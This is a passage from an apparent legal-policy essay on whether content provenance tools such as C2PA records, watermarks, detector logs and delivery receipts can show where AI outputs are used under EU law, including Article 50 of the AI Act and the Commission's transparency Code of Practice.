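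A legislature could sort outputs more simply, using reliance for scores and rankings, targeting for public content, and residence for systems that identify people from their faces or voices. This would handle the credit score, the logo and the face search sensibly. But it would still exclude the applicant in Milan, and the actress in Paris would lose protection against a deepfake aimed only at Brazilians. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) offers some support for sorting by function. It works through eight examples under different EU laws and finds that an agent's external effects, not its internal design, trigger each law.

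But an output's function can change. The Singapore company might publish its ratings on a free website as general information for buyers in Asia. The ratings are then public content, and the company has not targeted anyone in the EU. When the Milan retailer's agent reads the carpenter's rating and cancels his order, the same text becomes the basis of a decision about him. If the law classifies the rating by its function when published, the carpenter loses EU protection. If the law classifies it by how the retailer uses it, the company can't know which test applies until after it has published.

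## Whether provenance marks can show where an output is used

Whichever test a legislature chooses, someone has to prove where an output went. AI companies already attach provenance marks, meaning signed metadata or a watermark, to many of the images and videos their systems generate, and EU law now requires such marks for a large class of outputs. A regulator can often use these marks to identify the system that made an image, but they provide very little evidence of where anyone used it.

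### Signed metadata under the C2PA standard

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project of over 300 organisations and individuals. C2PA (2025) calls each signed record a Content Credential. Suppose a woman in Lyon asks an online image generator for a picture of a beach. The generator's software can then create a record in five steps:

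1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One might be that an AI model created it.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture, and adds the hash to the assertions.
3. It lists the assertions in a structure called a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It can ask an independent service for a time stamp, which proves that the picture and the record existed at that moment.
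5. It stores the record in the image file.

The company behind the generator holds the private key, so the company is the signer, not the woman who asked for the picture. A certificate links the key to the company, just as one links a secure website to its owner. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue these certificates.

Only two assertions are mandatory: the hash and a list of actions such as "created", "edited" or "published". Location is optional. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives a sample record for a photograph that includes a latitude and longitude on the coast of New Jersey. Those fields come from ordinary camera metadata and record where the camera was, but an AI image is made without a camera. A provider could add its own assertion about the user's location, but it would usually have to estimate that location from the user's IP address,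 and the record would contain any error in the estimate.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed an assertion since the company signed it. According to C2PA, it does not show that the assertion is true. If the provider's software wrongly recorded the woman as being in Geneva, the record would still pass every check.

A location stored outside the signed record is even less reliable. Since version 2.2 of the specification, from May 2025, signers have been able to leave a file's ordinary metadata out of the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, argues that software checking the file cannot detect changes to the parts a signer has left out. Someone could therefore change a GPS field in that metadata from Lyon to Geneva without invalidating the signature.

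People can also remove a location openly. When someone uses a picture in a new work, C2PA's current specification lets their software delete some of the older assertions, as long as it records the deletion. The software may not delete the hash or the list of actions. This protects people whose photographs would otherwise reveal where they live, but it also lets anyone who wants to avoid a country's law remove the location that might bring them under it.

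### When a platform strips the record

A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file has no provenance record. Social media sites often resize or compress uploaded pictures, which changes the file, and many also drop the record. C2PA describes such losses as routine on platforms that do not support its standard. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee, but membership alone does not show that an app keeps the records.

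*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that if a picture has no provenance record, a person may have taken it or an AI system may have made it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that someone can strip the real record and attach a fake one with a new signature.

C2PA's remedy is for the provider to keep a second copy of the record in an online repository and put an identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark. If a platform strips the original record, a viewer's software can read the identifier and retrieve the copy. If there is no watermark, the software can search by fingerprint, a summary of the picture's visible features. This search finds near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

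These searches are the closest the system comes to recording where a picture is used, because the repository's operator learns that somebody is examining it. C2PA leaves each operator to decide how to handle users' privacy.

### How an invisible watermark works

Software can watermark an image by slightly changing many pixels in a pattern that people cannot see. A detector built for that pattern searches the whole image, so it can often still find the pattern after someone crops or compresses the file.

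One common way to watermark text is to influence the model's choice of words. Before the model picks each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. A detector with the same key then counts the words from the favoured half, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text. Chance would produce 130 or more favoured words out of 200 less than once in 50,000 texts, but it would produce 13 or more out of 20, the same proportion, about 13% of the time. A short reply therefore can't carry a reliable watermark of this kind.

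Image watermarks typically hold between a few dozen and a few hundred bits. A country code needs only eight bits, which can represent 256 values. Giving each of the 243 million DreamStudio images in the Getty case a separate number would take 28 bits. A complete C2PA record is far too long to fit, so a watermark usually carries an identifier that leads to a record stored elsewhere.

A watermark has enough room to name a country, but it can't record an image's destination because the provider embeds the watermark before the image has gone anywhere.

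### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text and make them detectable as AI-generated. This duty now applies to older systems as well as new ones. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and content generated before 2 August 2026 does not need a mark.

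The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They make three commitments that matter here:

- They use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark where the format allows it. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text needs no watermark.
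- They offer a free detector to anyone their content may reach. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if their detector is expensive to run, but never charge authorities, journalists or researchers.
- They make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. Watermarks have no common standard, and a detector for one company's watermark generally cannot read another's. Someone who doesn't know which system made an image might have to try dozens of detectors. Signatories can solve this with a common way of sending queries to the right detector, a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector, a shared detector, or another method that works equally well.

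Signatories must test their marks against deliberate attacks and ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. The Code sets no minimum share of marks that must survive. According to the Code, there are no recognised benchmarks yet, so companies rely on internal tests and industry practice. Two companies could therefore both report low error rates even if one compressed its test images much more than the other.

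A provider may argue in court that an image without its watermark must have come from somewhere else. To assess that argument, the court would need to know how the provider tested its watermarks and whether people had handled the disputed image in a way similar to the tests. If ordinary sharing removed the watermark from only 5% of 243 million images, about 12 million would have none.

The Code encourages providers to include the company's name, the system's name and the time of generation in the metadata, and lets them add the model's version. It does not list the user's location. The European Commission explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who created it. Providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose, and they do not have to keep a full history of the content.

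Privacy groups wanted stronger limits. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the measure on signed metadata in the Code's second draft did not mention privacy, even though people disagree about which parts of such metadata are personal data. The final version encourages providers who add extra details to leave out sensitive information. Requiring every mark to contain the user's country would go against this approach.

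### Origin and destination

In its case against Stability AI, Getty had trouble showing which version of the model made an image and that the user was in the UK. A signed provenance record containing the version number would have solved the first problem but not the second.

A mark also stays the same wherever people take the content. When the Moroccan customer brings the British designer's logo to France, any mark in the file is as accurate as it was in Morocco, but nothing in the file shows that the logo has moved.

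Signatories commit to marking the output of systems they supply in the EU, but a company that sells the same image generator worldwide will probably find it easier to mark everything. A picture that someone made and posted in Brazil would then carry a mark too, so nobody could infer from a mark alone that an output was used in the EU.

C2PA records can show where content is used if later users also sign it. Suppose a French newspaper edits the beach picture and adds its own record listing the action "published". The signature identifies the newspaper, which is good evidence that someone used the picture in France. But signing is voluntary, and a business that hopes to avoid EU law has a reason not to sign.

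### Records that could show a destination

A provider that runs an online detector could log who checks which image and from where. Under the Code, it has to delete the submitted content immediately after the check, and it may keep only minimal data for a limited time to protect the service. Some detectors will run on the user's computer, and the provider may not learn of those checks.

Full logs would still be misleading. If a fact-checker in Berlin checks the Brazilian advertiser's deepfake for a mark, the log points to Germany, while viewers in Lisbon who believe the video and buy the product don't appear in it. People might also stop checking suspicious content if each check showed an AI company what they were looking at.

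It would be better to leave the evidence with the person who runs the check. The Code requires signatories to let users download a signed result that contains a hash of the content, the time and an identifier for the detector. The actress in Paris could use such a result to show that a particular company's system made the video. She would need other evidence, such as a viewer's testimony, to show that someone had watched it in the EU.

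Businesses that buy AI outputs could return a signed receipt for each one. In the loan example, the bank's receipt could include its legal name, the time, a hash of the score and the office that will make the decision. The Lagos company could then prove to an authority where it sent the score, and could not easily deny knowing that the score was going to France.

The bank would be giving its supplier detailed information about how it organises its lending. The hash would not keep the score secret either. If scores run from 0 to 1,000, anyone with the receipt can compute all 1,001 possible hashes and find the match, so the bank would have to add a secret random number to the score before hashing it. The receipt also proves only that the score was delivered. If the bank forwards the score to an insurer in Milan, the Lagos company will not find out unless the insurer sends a receipt too.

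Licence terms are cheaper and require no personal data. A provider can allow a customer to use outputs only in named countries, and a C2PA record can include this restriction in ODRL, a standard language for describing permissions. The terms are good evidence of what the provider expected, which matters if the law requires foreseeability. But they do not show where the customer used the outputs, and a provider could put "not for use in the EU" in every contract without checking whether anyone complies.

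The business that acts on an output can produce the best evidence of reliance by recording which decisions the output influenced, as Okoro and Radeljić advise, and which office made them. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically, usually for at least six months.

That duty works badly when the Lagos company runs the model and sends the Paris bank only a score. The company is the deployer, so it has to keep the system's logs, but it doesn't see what the bank decides. The bank knows what it decided but is not a deployer, so the duty in Article 26 does not apply to it. To require a record of the bank's decision, legislators would have to extend the duty to businesses that act on an output without running the system.

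Such a log would contain sensitive information about the woman's application and how individual loan officers work. Banks would be reluctant to show it to a supplier, and the supplier would have little way of knowing whether it was complete. As a compromise, the bank could keep the full log for regulators and send the Lagos company only a monthly count of decisions by country, similar to the counts companies keep for the French digital services tax. The company could then see whether EU law was likely to apply without learning about anyone's loan.

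A more intrusive option is to hide the user's identity in the content. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes this so that investigators can trace harmful content to the person who generated it. That could help the police find whoever made a fake nude image, but it still identifies the output's origin rather than where it is used. Whoever controlled the tracing system could also unmask a dissident who made a satirical picture of a president. The proposal conflicts with the Commission's view that marking should not involve information about the creator. People who run a model on their own computers could also leave the identifying information out.

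AI agents could carry identifiers linked to the businesses that operate them. If the Milan retailer's agent carried one when it asked for a rating of the carpenter in Tunis, the Singapore company would learn that an Italian business had sent the request. Faegre Drinker reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, agents must already disclose whom they act for when they deal directly with people. That duty doesn't extend to exchanges between agents.

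A permanent identifier would let the Singapore company follow the retailer's purchasing plans, including which suppliers it was considering and how often those plans changed. The retailer's agent could instead use a new identifier for each request and reveal only its operator's country. Companies in Italy and Singapore would then have to agree on a trusted body to keep the list that connects those identifiers to the retailer. The operator's country can also differ from the country where the output is used, for example if the retailer acts on the answer through a branch in Zurich.

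### Outputs that carry no mark

Article 50(2) aims to help people recognise artificial content, and the European Commission excludes many outputs that do not raise that concern. The exclusions include short sequences of numbers or letters, source code, messages sent only between machines, and systems that only select or rank existing content. The table applies these exclusions to the six situations from the previous comparison, assuming the marking duty covers each system's provider.

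| Output | Mark required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lagos company's credit score | No | It is a short number |
| Swiss employer's ranking of applicants | Probably not | It puts existing applications in order |
| UK designer's logo | Yes | It is a generated image |
| American company's face search results | No | They are existing photographs |
| Brazilian deepfake | Yes | It is a generated video |
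| Singapore agent's rating of the carpenter | No | Only another machine receives it |

The four outputs without a mark are the ones that businesses or police use to judge a particular person. The omission is deliberate, since people are unlikely to mistake a score of 540 for human creative work. A watermark would not work on such a short number anyway, because hiding information in it would change the score. A digital signature would work, because a company can sign a file that contains a number as easily as one that contains a picture. Legislators could therefore require signed records for scores, but they would need a different reason from the one behind Article 50(2).

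The exemption for source code also covers software that makes important decisions. If a bank uses an AI system to write the program that sets its lending cutoff, the program can affect thousands of applicants and have no provenance mark.

The Commission also narrowly exempts some closed business uses. The output must be strictly technical and intended only for a limited group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations, and the company must have safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. An engineering drawing for a factory can qualify, but a paragraph explaining why a woman in Lyon is a poor credit risk probably cannot, because it isn't strictly technical. If the Lagos company sent the bank both a score and a long written explanation, the explanation would probably need a watermark and the score would not.

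### What each tool could prove

The table compares the tools under the residence, enforcement and reliance tests, assuming that each tool works properly and that nobody has removed or falsified its records.

| Tool | Residence | Enforcement | Reliance | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | Nothing, unless someone adds the affected person's location | Who signed, but not where they have assets | Nothing, unless a later user also signs | Anyone with the intact file |
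| Invisible watermark | Nothing | Often which provider's system made the content, but not where the provider has assets | Nothing | Anyone with the right detector |
| Detector's query log | Roughly where the person checking was, who may not be the affected person | Nothing about those responsible | That someone examined the content, but not that they acted on it | The detector's operator, for a short time |
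| Delivery receipt | Nothing, unless it includes the affected person's address | Which business received the output, but not where all its assets are | Where the output arrived, but not what happened next | Both businesses, and an authority that obtains the receipt |
| Territorial licence | Nothing | Who the customer is, but not whether an authority can reach it | Where the provider allowed use, but not where use took place | Both businesses, and an authority that obtains the contract |
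| Log kept by the business that acts | The affected person's address, if it is on file | Which office acted, but not where the provider has assets | Which decision the output influenced and where, but only if the entries are honest | The business itself, and an authority that obtains the log |
| AI agent's identifier | Nothing | Which business operates the agent, if the identifier reveals it | The operator's country, which may not be where it acts | The other agent's operator and the body that issues identifiers |
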